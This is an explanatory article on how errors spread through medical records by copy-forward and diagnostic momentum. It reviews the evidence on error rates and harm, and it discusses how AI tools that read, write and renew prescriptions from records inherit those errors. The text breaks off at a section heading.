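# Deference to medical records: what research on medical error teaches about AI systems that read and act on them

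## What does it mean to defer to a medical record?

A medical record is where doctors, nurses and other clinicians write down what a patient complained of, what they found, what they think is wrong and what they have done about it. In most hospitals it is now a computer file called the electronic health record. To defer to the record is to treat an entry as true because it is there, without checking the observation it should be based on. Clinicians do this all day, and language models (AI systems that take in and produce text) now do it too, since hospitals have begun to use them to summarise records, write in them and, in a few places, act on them.

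*Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012), published on a US government patient-safety site, describes a case that shows how deference can go wrong. A 78-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes came to an emergency department with new chest pain. Under past medical history, his record listed "PE", which doctors use for pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Someone who has had one clot is more likely to have another, so after the first tests ruled out a heart problem, the physician ordered a CT scan of the chest. When he went to the bedside to explain the scan, the patient said he had never had a clot or taken blood thinners.

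The physician went back through the record and found that the false history was several years old and was now on the summary list of the man's illnesses. He found the first "PE" in an entry from nearly a decade earlier, where it plainly meant "physical examination". Someone had probably pasted the letters under the wrong heading, and later authors had carried them forward.

The man left the emergency department unharmed, and someone added a line to his record stating that he had never had a pulmonary embolism. Hirschtick doubted that this would settle the matter. By then the record held many entries for the embolism and one against it, and the next author might copy one of the wrong ones. The number of entries is misleading, because ten notes that repeat a diagnosis are ten pieces of evidence only if ten people looked into it. Here nobody had, so all the entries together were no stronger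 evidence than the original mistake.

### The parts of a record

Progress notes make up much of a record. At each visit, or on each day of a hospital stay, a physician writes a note recording the patient's account, the examination findings and the plan. Nurses keep their own notes.

The problem list is a short summary of the patient's illnesses. It goes back to 1968, when the physician Lawrence Weed proposed organising the whole record around it, according to *Clinician attitudes toward and use of electronic problem lists*. According to *Automation of a problem list using natural language processing*, Weed complained that progress notes had no consistent structure and proposed a list that those caring for the patient would scrupulously maintain. In practice, who maintains the list varies. *Electronic problem list documentation of chronic kidney disease and quality of care*, a study of 12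 clinics on one record system, notes that specialists could add diagnoses but that primary care physicians were most likely to do so.

The allergy list names the medicines and other substances that have harmed the patient. Whoever takes the history fills it in, often on the patient's word alone. The medication list starts with prescriptions, and staff amend it when they ask what the patient actually takes. Unlike notes and lists, which describe the patient, orders are instructions to give a drug, draw blood or perform a scan. Physicians and other authorized prescribers sign them, and nurses, pharmacists and technicians carry them out.

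Software also reads these entries, and did so long before language models. In the 12 clinics, a reminder to prescribe a certain class of blood-pressure drug appeared when the problem list contained chronic kidney disease and two blood-pressure readings were above 140/90. This reminder depended on someone having entered the diagnosis, and it would have appeared even if the diagnosis was wrong. Another reminder for the same drugs used blood pressure and a blood test of kidney function instead of the problem list.

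### Why deference usually makes sense

An emergency physician who believed nothing in the record would have to repeat years of medicine before treating anyone. A surgeon cannot re-examine a tumour that a colleague removed in 2015, and no one wants to confirm a penicillin allergy by giving penicillin to a sick patient. Patients forget things or arrive unconscious. So clinicians use the lists in the record, as *Meaningful Use of Electronic Health Records* describes, to get to know a patient and see why he or she takes a particular medicine.

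Clinicians often have less than a full record to go on. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on prescription renewals describes emergency staff who rely on pharmacy data or the patient's own account, and covering doctors who approve refills from a queue with little review of recent tests. Precise national data on the depth of that review are limited, according to the memorandum, but these practices are familiar, and clinicians could not do their work if they had to verify every fact.

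Most entries in a medical record are probably right, though the evidence is less reassuring than one would like. In *Use and satisfaction with key functions*, a survey of primary care providers, 70% called the problem list helpful and 51% called it unreliable and inaccurate. *Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record* reports that the list's main faults are that practitioners disagree about what belongs on it, major illnesses are left off, and minor or inactive ones accumulate. Hirschtick cites work that found errors in almost 40% of medication lists. These findings describe whole lists, so they don't show how often a single entry is wrong. If one line in a list of twelve is wrong, the list is inaccurate, but a clinician who trusts any one line still has an eleven in twelve chance of being right.

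It makes sense to defer to an entry in a medical record when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm of acting on the error, is less than the burden of checking. Doctors don't need to verify an old appendectomy before treating a sore throat, but it is worth asking again about an allergy to a drug they are about to inject, even if the allergy list is nearly always right. By this standard the emergency physician's suspicion was reasonable, because an unnecessary CT scan costs money and exposes the patient to some radiation, while a missed clot may be fatal. But he had no sign that one quick question to the patient would overturn the entry.

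### Three ways in which it fails

Deference to a medical record fails when nobody ever checked the entry, when the reader cannot tell that it was never checked, or when the person who knows the entry is wrong does not say so.

Even conscientious people leave entries unchecked. In the survey of primary care providers, 73% accepted personal responsibility for keeping the problem list current and 68% reported that they did so. Yet 60% wrongly believed that recording a diagnosis for a visit updated the list automatically, so a list can go unmaintained even when the providers feel responsible for it. A doctor who signed a paper note took responsibility for everything in it, but Hirschtick suggests that an electronic signature means little more than that the author copied the earlier text accurately, which leaves responsibility with previous authors who are not named.

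It can be hard for a reader to tell who or what produced an entry, when, and from what observation or earlier text, because pasted words look like newly written ones. Occasionally the content reveals the error. PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* describes a 56-year-old man whose problem list included a caesarean section and a hysterectomy. His wife often came with him to the clinic, and someone had copied her history into his record. Even that entry remained for several years, until a physician new to the practice read the file. A past embolism in a 78-year-old with chest pain is much more plausible, and the letters "PE" looked the same as they would have if somebody had confirmed the diagnosis.

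In Hirschtick's case, the patient knew better than the record and said so. In PSNet's other case, the nurses' notes contradicted the surgical team's. The patient was a 38-year-old man in hospital after a motorcycle crash. From day 5 to day 10, the surgical team's notes contained the same examination, filled in automatically from an earlier note, with the phrase "moves all extremities". On day 8 a nurse recorded that his legs, which had drawn back from a stimulus the day before, no longer did. On day 9 a nurse wrote that he could not move either leg and that the team was aware. The team did not repeat the MRI scan until day 13, when it showed a large collection of blood pressing on the spinal cord. Surgeons operated at once, but six months later he was still almost completely paralysed below the neck.

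PSNet's commentary leaves open what happened between the nurse and the doctors. Perhaps the nurse never told them, or told a team that was not responsible for the patient, or told the right team and got no response. The nurse had written down the information that could have corrected the surgeons' notes, in the same record, but evidently that was not enough. The commentary cites an audit in which physicians opened fewer than 20% of nurses' notes, and about 16% were never read by anyone.

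Hospital researchers have studied three habits that bring these conditions about:

- Copy-forward is the reuse of text from an earlier note in a new one, by hand or through a built-in function, and it carries false entries along with true ones.
- Diagnostic momentum is the tendency of a diagnosis to gain certainty as it passes from one clinician to the next, without new evidence.
- Silence before rank is the failure of nurses and junior doctors to voice a concern to someone senior, and it grows with the authority gradient, the difference in rank between the two.

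### What AI systems do with records in late 2026

The simplest use is reading. In the summer of 2025, Stanford Health Care gave its staff ChatEHR, a chat window inside the record where they can ask questions about a patient. According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), the system fetches current data through a read connection and divides the work among several simultaneous calls to a language model, such as one for medications and another for laboratory results. ChatEHR is an AI record reader: a model that takes a patient's record as input and returns a summary, an answer, a diagnosis or a recommendation. Penn's *Chart Hero*, which was in testing with just over 50 users in January 2026, does similar work and attaches links to the source entries. Links help users trace a statement to its source, but the source itself may be wrong. In the "PE" case,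 a link would have led the physician to the problem list, which contained the error.

Such tools are now widely used. Epic, the company behind one of the most widely used record systems in the United States, reported early in 2026 that clinicians were using its AI chart summaries more than 16 million times a month. By August, Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* put the number of organisations using the summaries at over 300. In Epic's own survey, 68% of users said that summaries drawing on other organisations' notes gave them information they would not otherwise have found. This is a benefit, but it also means that many users are seeing facts from notes they would not have opened themselves, so they are poorly placed to doubt those facts.

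Models write in the record as well. Epic's charting tool, dated to February 2026 in the company's *Real Results Right Now*, uses the conversation between clinician and patient to draft the visit note and queue up orders. Houston Methodist extended it to bedside nursing in March. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports a small pilot in which a model drafted discharge summaries, which tell a patient's other doctors about a hospital stay. Errors were rare and physicians reported less burnout, though they saved only a modest amount of time. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci point out in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) that when models both read and write the record, one model's text becomes another's input.

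An order in a queue still waits for a clinician, but an AI agent, a language model that can itself do things such as query the record, write to it or place an order, need not wait. If a record reader had included the embolism in a summary of the 78-year-old's record, the physician would have ordered the scan, gone to explain it and heard the truth, as he did in the actual case. That conversation exposed the error, and it took place only because a doctor had a scan to explain. An agent that placed the order directly would have removed the doctor's reason for having it.

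*CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) reports that companies are testing agents that operate record systems and insurers' websites to handle referrals and requests for approval of treatment. The best-documented case of an agent that prescribes is in Utah, where the company Doctronic runs a pilot for renewing existing prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the steps. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system compares the prescription with Surescripts, a national store of prescription data, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer dose or schedule. It then asks the patient about the reason for the medicine, side effects, other drugs, allergies and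 recent illness. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy, except that a physician must review it first for the first 250 patients.

This design leaves some chances to correct an error, because the agent questions the patient, and the pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and may refer it to a doctor. However, the state's memorandum notes that a doctor may have stopped a medicine at a recent visit while the old prescription remains active in the dispensing data. Nothing in those data would then contradict the request, and unless the patient mentioned the change, the agent could renew the drug. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes researchers who wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

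The memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full record or take a free video appointment, but let them decline both. It argues that a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah. It also presents the list of permitted drugs as reassuring because the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This reassurance is weak, since the same memorandum asks for blood tests before or soon after renewals of several drugs on the list.

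In the summer of 2026, seven months into the pilot, doctors were still reviewing the decisions of Utah's AI agent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September, and that in 13 of the renewals physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with it over safety.

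Doctronic's more favourable figure comes from the first five months. In 97% of the cases where the AI recommended renewal, at least one of two company physicians found it appropriate. The physicians relied on the information the AI had gathered, so if a doctor elsewhere had stopped the medicine and the patient had not mentioned it, they would have had no more reason to object than the AI did.

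## How does a mistake spread through a patient's record, and how often does it cause harm?

A doctor on a hospital ward often builds today's note from yesterday's, just as Doctronic's reviewers relied on what the AI had gathered. Because the two notes agree, a later reader may mistake one observation for two. Researchers understand fairly well how a mistake spreads this way. They know much less about how often it harms patients, and one figure in circulation is nearly fourteen times too high.

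### From one entry to many

*Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017), a review of the research on copying, recounts a case in which a mistake spread through the record and the patient was harmed. A patient on chemotherapy who had previously had a pulmonary embolism was admitted to hospital with diarrhoea and dehydration. The admission note included a plan to give heparin, a drug that prevents clots, but nobody ordered it. When the patient moved to another service, the doctors there copied the line about heparin from note to note for five days, presumably believing that the patient was receiving the drug. Shortly after discharge, the patient had another embolism and had to return to hospital.

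The sequence begins with an entry. The line about heparin accurately stated what the doctor intended, but it became misleading once no order followed. Other entries are false from the start, for example when a clinician with several records open pastes text into the wrong one. Text can also change its meaning when someone moves it. In another case in the review, a family history of cancer ended up on the patient's own problem list, and insurers accused the patient of withholding information. Templates, which fill a note with standard wording, can insert normal examination findings that nobody observed.

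Next, somebody copies the entry. The person copying could catch the mistake by asking the patient or looking up the order, but many don't check. Tsou and colleagues cite a survey of 143 dermatology residents (doctors in specialist training) in which 83% reported copying an earlier author's account of a patient's history without confirming it. Copied notes do often get edited. In a study of 372 inpatient notes with copied material at one Veterans Affairs hospital, authors had substantially edited nearly 90% and left only six unchanged. But an author can revise most of a note and still leave in a false sentence, which the new text around it makes look current.

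The copied sentence also loses its original date and author, because it now appears under a new date and above the copier's signature. MDedge, a medical news site, gives the example of a note that mentions blood in the urine "6 days ago", which is wrong as soon as anyone copies it on a later day. In one of the review's cases, for five and a half weeks, daily notes described a comatose patient as two days out of surgery. A physician who believed them opened a conversation with the family by mentioning the recent operation, and the family's trust never recovered. Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and students at Oregon Health & Science University for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*. Some said that they or their colleagues copied from other people's notes without citing them or verifying the content.

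As more authors do this, the entry appears in notes from different people and departments. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) calls the result "viral copies of errata" and argues that such errors can become impossible to correct, because there are too many copies and no way to mark information as wrong. The amount of text may also explain why readers seldom trace a statement back to its source. In the paper's data, from the University of Pennsylvania's health system, the median patient's record ran to 4,285 words, so a physician with ten such patients in a day would have more than 80 pages to review. Few physicians with that much to read will work out that a cardiologist, a surgeon and a resident all took a diagnosis from the same old note, and it is natural to assume that the three reached it independently.

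### Why three copies are worth one entry

An example with invented numbers shows how wrong this assumption can be. Suppose 5% of a group of patients have a condition. A clinician who checks for it records the diagnosis for 90% of the patients who have it and, mistakenly, for 2% of those who don't. A patient with the condition is then 45 times as likely to have the diagnosis recorded as a patient without it.

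Out of 1,000 such patients, 50 have the condition, and 45 of these have the entry in their records. Of the 950 without the condition, 19 have the entry by mistake. So 45 of the 64 patients with the entry have the condition, and a reader who sees the entry should be about 70% confident that it is correct.

If three clinicians each assess every patient without seeing the others' answers, all three will record the diagnosis for about 36 of the 50 patients who have the condition (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 50) and for almost none of the other 950 (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 950 is less than 0.01). A reader who sees all three diagnoses in a patient's record can be more than 99.9% confident that the patient has the condition.

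But if the second and third clinicians copied the first, all 64 patients have three entries and only 45 of them have the condition, so the right level of confidence is still 70%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after the entries = odds before × ratio for entry 1 × ratio for entry 2 × ratio for entry 3

Each ratio compares two probabilities of seeing an entry, given the earlier ones: the probability if the patient has the condition, divided by the probability if the patient does not. The starting odds are 1 to 19, and three independent entries each multiply the odds by 45. A copied entry has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, because the copier would have copied it whether or not it was true.

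Real copiers sometimes notice mistakes, so a real copy can be worth slightly more than this. Say that each copier removes one false entry in five and never removes a true one. A surviving copy then has a ratio of 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25, and an original with two copies should make the reader about 79% confident. One independent clinician who agreed with the first would have raised the figure to 99%. (Clinicians can also fail to be independent without copying anything, for example if they all ask the same patient and the patient misremembers.)

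Three notes with the same diagnosis can look identical but may justify anything from 70% confidence to near certainty, depending on what each author did before writing. The notes usually don't show what that was.

### How much of a note is old text

In 2016 the record system at the University of California, San Francisco could label the text of a note as typed, copied or imported from elsewhere in the record. The National Academy of Medicine's *Characterizing the source of text in electronic health record progress notes* reports that the tool worked character by character. Wang and colleagues used it on 23,630 notes written over eight months. The American Medical Association's article *Copy, paste, repeat* reports that 46% of the text was copied, 36% was imported (laboratory results and vital signs, for example) and only 18% was typed. These proportions differed little among medical students,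 residents and hospital physicians.

Steinkamp and colleagues studied a much larger collection, all 104 million notes that Penn's staff wrote about adult patients from 2015 through 2020, or about 33 billion words. They had no labels, so they searched for repeated text. Their program checked every run of ten consecutive words in each note and marked those that had already appeared in that patient's record. By this test, 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and the duplicated share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Of the duplicated text, 45.9% came from a different author.

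Part of that rise probably comes from the method. The collection began on January 1, 2015, so a sentence copied that spring from a 2014 note counted as new, while a 2020 note could be matched against five years of earlier text. Two studies from Oregon avoid this problem and still find an increase. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) compared outpatient notes only with the same author's previous note on the same patient. The median share of identical text rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. In the newest study, *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) measured copying in 60,127 notes from an intensive care unit, using software labels like those in San Francisco. The share of copied text in residents' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, but it did not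 change in notes by attending physicians, the senior doctors in charge.

Much of the repeated text, however, got there without anyone copying and pasting it. Using software labels for their 2018 notes, Rule and colleagues found that only 14.7% of the text was copied, while 55.9% came from templates. This matters to the reader because a template may have inserted a current medication list or the same normal examination as the day before.

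### Why clinicians copy

The people Corby and colleagues interviewed valued copying, though none of them denied that it introduces errors. One faculty member called it "a survival mechanism", and others said it improved communication between teams. They also thought that copying made some information more accurate, because a doctor who pastes a radiologist's report can't mistype it. In a survey cited by Tsou and colleagues, nearly 80% of physicians agreed that copying had improved the documentation of the whole hospital stay, and 82% wanted to keep using it. A quarter thought it made notes more likely to lead to a mistake in patient care.

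Steinkamp and colleagues go further and argue that copying is a rational response to the way records work. Each author must write a separate document for each visit or day, so a fact that is still true in week three becomes hard to find unless somebody writes it again. Telephone notes contain little duplicated text, but they average only 42 new words, so a reader would have to open ten or more to find 500 new words. If hospitals banned copying and changed nothing else, readers would have to search hundreds of short notes for important facts.

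Payment rules add to the pressure. *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* quotes an attending surgeon as saying, "A good note is one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" Another surgeon had designed templates to meet every financial and legal requirement and considered many of the rules arbitrary.

Whether copying saves time is less certain than its users believe. Grattan and colleagues cite research in outpatient clinics where copying did not help doctors finish their notes sooner and was sometimes associated with later completion and more work after hours. Workload may explain this association, since busy doctors may both copy more and finish later, and one faculty member in the Oregon interviews reported copying more when busy. Other tools may reduce the need for copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*,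 an emergency department study, found less copied-forward text in notes written with AI assistance, though it did not assess the notes' accuracy.

### How often copied text is wrong

Grattan and colleagues also checked copied text for errors. A reviewer took 180 residents' notes from 2022, of which 173 were usable, and compared the copied passages with laboratory results, scan reports, signed orders and the log of medicines given. The reviewer found 521 errors, with at least one in 149 notes (86%). In 46% of the notes, some of the copied text came from another author.

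Of the 521 errors, 320 were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. The other 201, slightly more than one per note, were statements that misdescribed the patient's care or condition. Of these, 58 had once been true but were out of date. One note reported that a patient's oxygen measurement had improved and that the team was stopping a heart drug, but the measurement had since fallen and the team had restarted the drug.

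This is strong evidence that errors are common in copied text, at least in intensive care, where a patient's condition changes by the hour, but weaker evidence that copying caused them. The reviewer saw only copied text, so there is no error rate for typed or templated text to compare. If copying were the main cause, one would also expect notes with more copied text to have more errors. Only out-of-date statements followed that pattern, and the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is perfect). That result fits the mechanism, since a statement that was true when first written is likely to become false if it is copied for long enough while the patient's condition changes.

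### How often it harms patients

Tsou and colleagues included 51 publications in their review and found just two studies that related copying to how patients fared.

*Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013) is the more important of the two. It covered visits to primary care clinics in two American health systems between October 2006 and September 2007. A computer search found patients who had returned unexpectedly or gone into hospital within 14 days of a visit, and physicians read all of their records along with a random sample of ordinary ones. They counted an error when the information for the right diagnosis was available at the first visit, or when an abnormal finding should have led to further tests. They confirmed 190 errors, and a reviewer then judged what had gone wrong in each.

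In 14 of the 190 cases (7.4%), the practitioner had copied earlier progress notes into the note for the visit. Copying mistakes contributed to the error in 5 of those 14 cases (35.7%). That is 2.6% of all 190 cases, which matches the figure in the review.

Dean (2018), in *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety*, gives a very different number. The essay, published on PSNet, the US government site that had published the "PE" case, states that there were 190 errors and then attributes "more than 35% of the errors" to copying. That would be about 68 cases instead of five. The 35.7% was a percentage of the 14 cases with a copied note, but Dean left that out. The same paragraph of the essay cites the review by Tsou and colleagues, which has the correct figure. Becker's Hospital Review's *Copy and pasting in EHRs is a blot on our profession* then reported Dean's version to hospital managers as 35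 percent of 190 diagnostic errors, so it is not independent support for the number.

Even the correct figure is imprecise. With only five cases, the real share could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The reviewers also found that the practitioner had failed to review earlier documentation in 29 of the 190 cases (15.3%), so neglecting the record contributed to more of these errors than copying from it did.

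The second study, by Turchin and colleagues in 2011, examined patients with diabetes whose doctors recorded advice on diet, exercise and weight. The researchers treated a counselling entry as copied if it was worded identically to the one in the same clinician's previous note. They measured how soon patients reached their target for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over the past few months. According to Tsou and colleagues, each additional counselling session per month recorded in its own wording was associated with a 4.35-fold higher rate of reaching the target. Copied entries had no measurable effect.

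In many cases, the counselling recorded in copied notes may never have taken place. This is more plausible than Dean's description of copied counselling as less effective, because a patient doesn't receive the wording of a note. In the part of their discussion reproduced in the blog post *Electronic Health Records .. do they reveal actual Patient Care ?* (2011), Turchin and colleagues themselves question whether copied documentation reliably represents care, and they allow for both honest mistakes and deliberate falsification. Doctors who write fresh notes may also be more persuasive or have more motivated patients. On any of these readings, the study is more relevant to whether the record is true than to whether copying injures people.

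Beyond these two studies, the evidence is mostly individual cases. A man left an emergency department with a new heart rhythm disorder and instructions to get a stress test from his own doctor. That doctor did not diagnose heart disease and copied the same assessment and plan through 12 visits over two years. The man died of a heart attack, and the doctor was found liable. In another case, the first note on a feverish infant recorded no exposure to tuberculosis, although the family had recently travelled to a country where it was common. Later notes repeated this for two weeks, until an emergency department diagnosed tuberculous meningitis. The child survived with serious lasting damage.

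Cases like these show that harm is possible, but neither they nor incident reports can establish how often it happens. A safety organisation that collects incident reports had only 12 involving copying from 2013 to 2015, none serious. Its programme director, Lorraine Possanza, told PSQH that such events often go unreported and that people tend not to recognise copying's role in them.

### What record reviews cannot show about cause

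The study of primary care errors by Singh and colleagues did not show that copying caused harm, although Tsou and colleagues write that it demonstrated a "causative link" between the two. Singh and colleagues were more careful. To show that copying caused a missed diagnosis, they would have had to know that the same doctor, on the same day, would have made the diagnosis if the software had required a fresh note. A doctor with six minutes for a visit might copy the old history and also skip the examination, and then the shortage of time would explain both. The researchers did not question the doctors involved, and they acknowledged that hindsight could have influenced the reviewers, who knew how each case had turned out.

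The judgements were also hard to reproduce. A second reviewer independently assessed what had gone wrong in a tenth of the cases, and agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The study did not report how often doctors copied notes at visits without an error. If they did so in 7.4% of those visits too, copying would not be associated with error.

Grattan and colleagues cite newer studies of larger groups of patients, in which heavy duplication was associated with more readmissions and more hospital-acquired infections. But very sick patients stay longer and accumulate more notes. At Penn, duplication rose with the number of notes in a record, approaching 60% in the largest records. So we should expect patients whose records have the most duplication to do worse even if copying were harmless.

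Record reviews can also miss harm, because the reviewer usually has only the record to go on. If it shows identical examinations on successive days, the doctor may have found the same thing twice or may have examined the patient only once. The nurses' notes revealed the error in the case of the paralysed motorcyclist, but often nothing else in the record will contradict a mistake. Reviewers in the primary care study were looking for missed diagnoses, so they would not have counted harm from false diagnoses, such as years of treatment for a disease that existed only in the record.

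## Why is an existing diagnosis hard to dislodge?

A diagnosis can outlast the evidence for it even when no one copies any text, because clinicians also pass diagnoses on in conversation, in referral letters and at handovers, when one doctor or team transfers a patient to another. *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making* (Croskerry, 2002) lists diagnostic momentum, the tendency of a diagnosis "to become established without adequate evidence", as one of thirty ways an emergency physician's judgement can go wrong.

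Croskerry describes a typical sequence in which a friend or relative guesses the cause of the symptoms and tells the patient, who tells a paramedic, who tells a nurse, who tells the physician. By then the guess may look almost certain. Croskerry writes that anyone who accepts a diagnosis passed along this way has inherited someone else's thinking.

Momentum is easy to confuse with three other errors, and an invented patient helps to separate them. A woman arrives breathless, with a fast pulse, and says that she has had panic attacks before. If her doctor decides at once that this is another attack, and then gives too little weight to a pulse that stays fast, he is anchoring. If he sends her home without checking for a clot in her lungs, he has also committed premature closure, which means adopting a diagnosis before verifying it. Framing is the influence of how someone presents the case.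 He might have thought differently about "a breathless woman with a pulse of 120" than about "the anxious woman in bed four". Momentum involves more people. It occurs if he instead admits her with "probably panic", the ward team hears "panic", and a week later a specialist reads that she has a panic disorder.

The errors often occur together. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students written cases, some of which contained a striking but misleading finding. The students should have taken longer on those cases if the finding made them weigh two rival diagnoses, and less time if it made them stop early. The researchers concluded that the students stopped early.

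### How "possible" drops out

Doctors often have to treat patients before they are sure of the diagnosis. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) therefore describes a diagnosis as a hypothesis, and advises doctors to explain to the patient how uncertain it is. The next doctor also needs that explanation but may not get it.

Kshatri's (2026) literature review, *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, gives examples of how the uncertainty disappears. An emergency doctor treats upper abdominal pain as gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining) but has not ruled out a heart attack, and wants a second blood test for heart damage if the pain returns. If the doctor passes on only the word "gastritis", the ward team gets the conclusion without the reasoning or the alternative. Similarly, the label "UTI" (a urinary infection) in a confused old woman can hide a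 stroke. These examples are Kshatri's own, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Losing the qualifier makes a diagnosis harder to overturn. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the emergency doctor thinks gastritis is 70% likely and a heart attack 30%. The ward doctor sees only "gastritis" and takes it to be 90% likely, because the diagnoses her colleagues state flatly are usually right. A new finding then comes in that is five times as likely with a heart attack as with gastritis. The emergency doctor's odds would shift from 70:30 to 70:150, so he would put gastritis at 32% and focus on the heart. The ward doctor's odds shift from 90:10 to 90:50, so she still puts gastritis at 64% and keeps treating the stomach.

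The doctor has weighed the new finding correctly and made a reasonable guess about what her colleague meant. Diagnostic momentum can therefore build even when each person in the chain acts sensibly, which is one reason to distinguish it from errors in a single doctor's thinking.

Treatment can also remove the signs that would have contradicted a diagnosis. A patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may arrive with very low blood pressure, receive fluids and reach the ward with a normal reading, so the ward team underestimates the illness. A patient's improvement also seems to confirm the diagnosis, although the National Academies warn that it doesn't prove that the treatment worked or that the diagnosis was right. Other evidence arrives late, and Kshatri points out that results may come back after the patient has left the emergency department, when it is unclear who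 should read and act on them.

The tone of a handover may affect what the receiver remembers. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, clinicians correctly recalled 77% of the clinical information after a handover that blamed the patient, compared with 93% after a neutral one. When all the kinds of biased language in the study were combined, the gap was smaller (88% after biased handovers, 92% after neutral ones) and could have been due to chance.

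If handovers regularly made wrong diagnoses harder to correct, we might expect patients who were handed over to do worse. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* examined 21,136 emergency visits in Quebec City that ended in admission, about half of which included a handover between emergency physicians. It found no significant difference in deaths, intensive care or length of stay. The estimate for deaths was 11% higher after a handover, with a margin of error from 6% lower to 30% higher, so a moderate harm remains possible. A handover also brings in a second doctor, who may notice what the first one missed, and this could offset any harm from errors that became harder to correct.

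### One line written at triage

The best large-scale evidence covers one link in Croskerry's chain, from nurse to physician. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (2023), Ly, Shekelle and Song used US Veterans Affairs hospital records from 2011 to 2018. They examined 108,019 emergency visits for shortness of breath by patients with heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly. Worsening heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism.

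Before the doctor sees the patient, a triage nurse enters a short reason for the visit. In 4.1% of these visits, the nurse mentioned heart failure, for example "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure). All the patients had already been diagnosed with heart failure, so mentioning it mainly made a known fact more prominent.

Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for differences between patients, including earlier clots, cancer, recent surgery, heart rate, oxygen level and severity of heart failure.

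| Outcome, after adjustment | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Time to that test, among those tested | 90.4 min | 74.9 min | +15.5 min (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
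| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

Doctors tested less often for embolism when the nurse had mentioned heart failure, yet about the same proportion of these patients turned out to have one. Ly and colleagues infer that the mention delayed some diagnoses. Where the nurse had mentioned heart failure, doctors diagnosed 43 embolisms within 30 days, two of them in the emergency department. Where the nurse had not, they diagnosed 1,081, of which 231 (21%) were in the emergency department. At that rate, one would expect about nine of the 43 to be diagnosed in the emergency department, so the inference depends on an apparent delay in about seven patients.

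The 30-day figure also depends on the assumption that an embolism found in week three was already there at the first visit. It includes only embolisms that somebody looked for. If doctors continued to test the labelled patients less after those patients left the emergency department, the figure would leave out some embolisms.

The study's main weakness is that the label was not assigned at random. Patients whose visit reason mentioned heart failure had been in hospital for it more often in the previous year (0.9 admissions on average, against 0.5), and fewer of them had a fast heart rate, a sign of embolism (13.7% against 21.2%). Their doctors therefore had some reason to test less. Adjusting for these differences narrowed the gap in testing only from 5.2 percentage points to 4.6, which suggests they explain little of it. But the data did not include everything a doctor would see, such as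 swelling in both legs, or what a triage nurse might know about a patient who kept coming in with the same problem.

Patients may also have framed their own symptoms. Someone who tells the nurse that his heart failure is playing up will probably tell the doctor the same, so the doctor may be responding to the patient rather than to the nurse's note. Ly and colleagues could not exclude this explanation. It competes with the idea that doctors anchor on what they read, but it fits Croskerry's account of diagnostic momentum well, because the chain he describes often starts with a layperson's theory.

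The findings come from patients with one condition in one health system, and almost all of them were men. Ly and colleagues do not know whether the delay hurt anyone, and they think anchoring probably contributes little to late diagnosis of embolism compared with other causes.

### What happens when researchers supply the diagnosis

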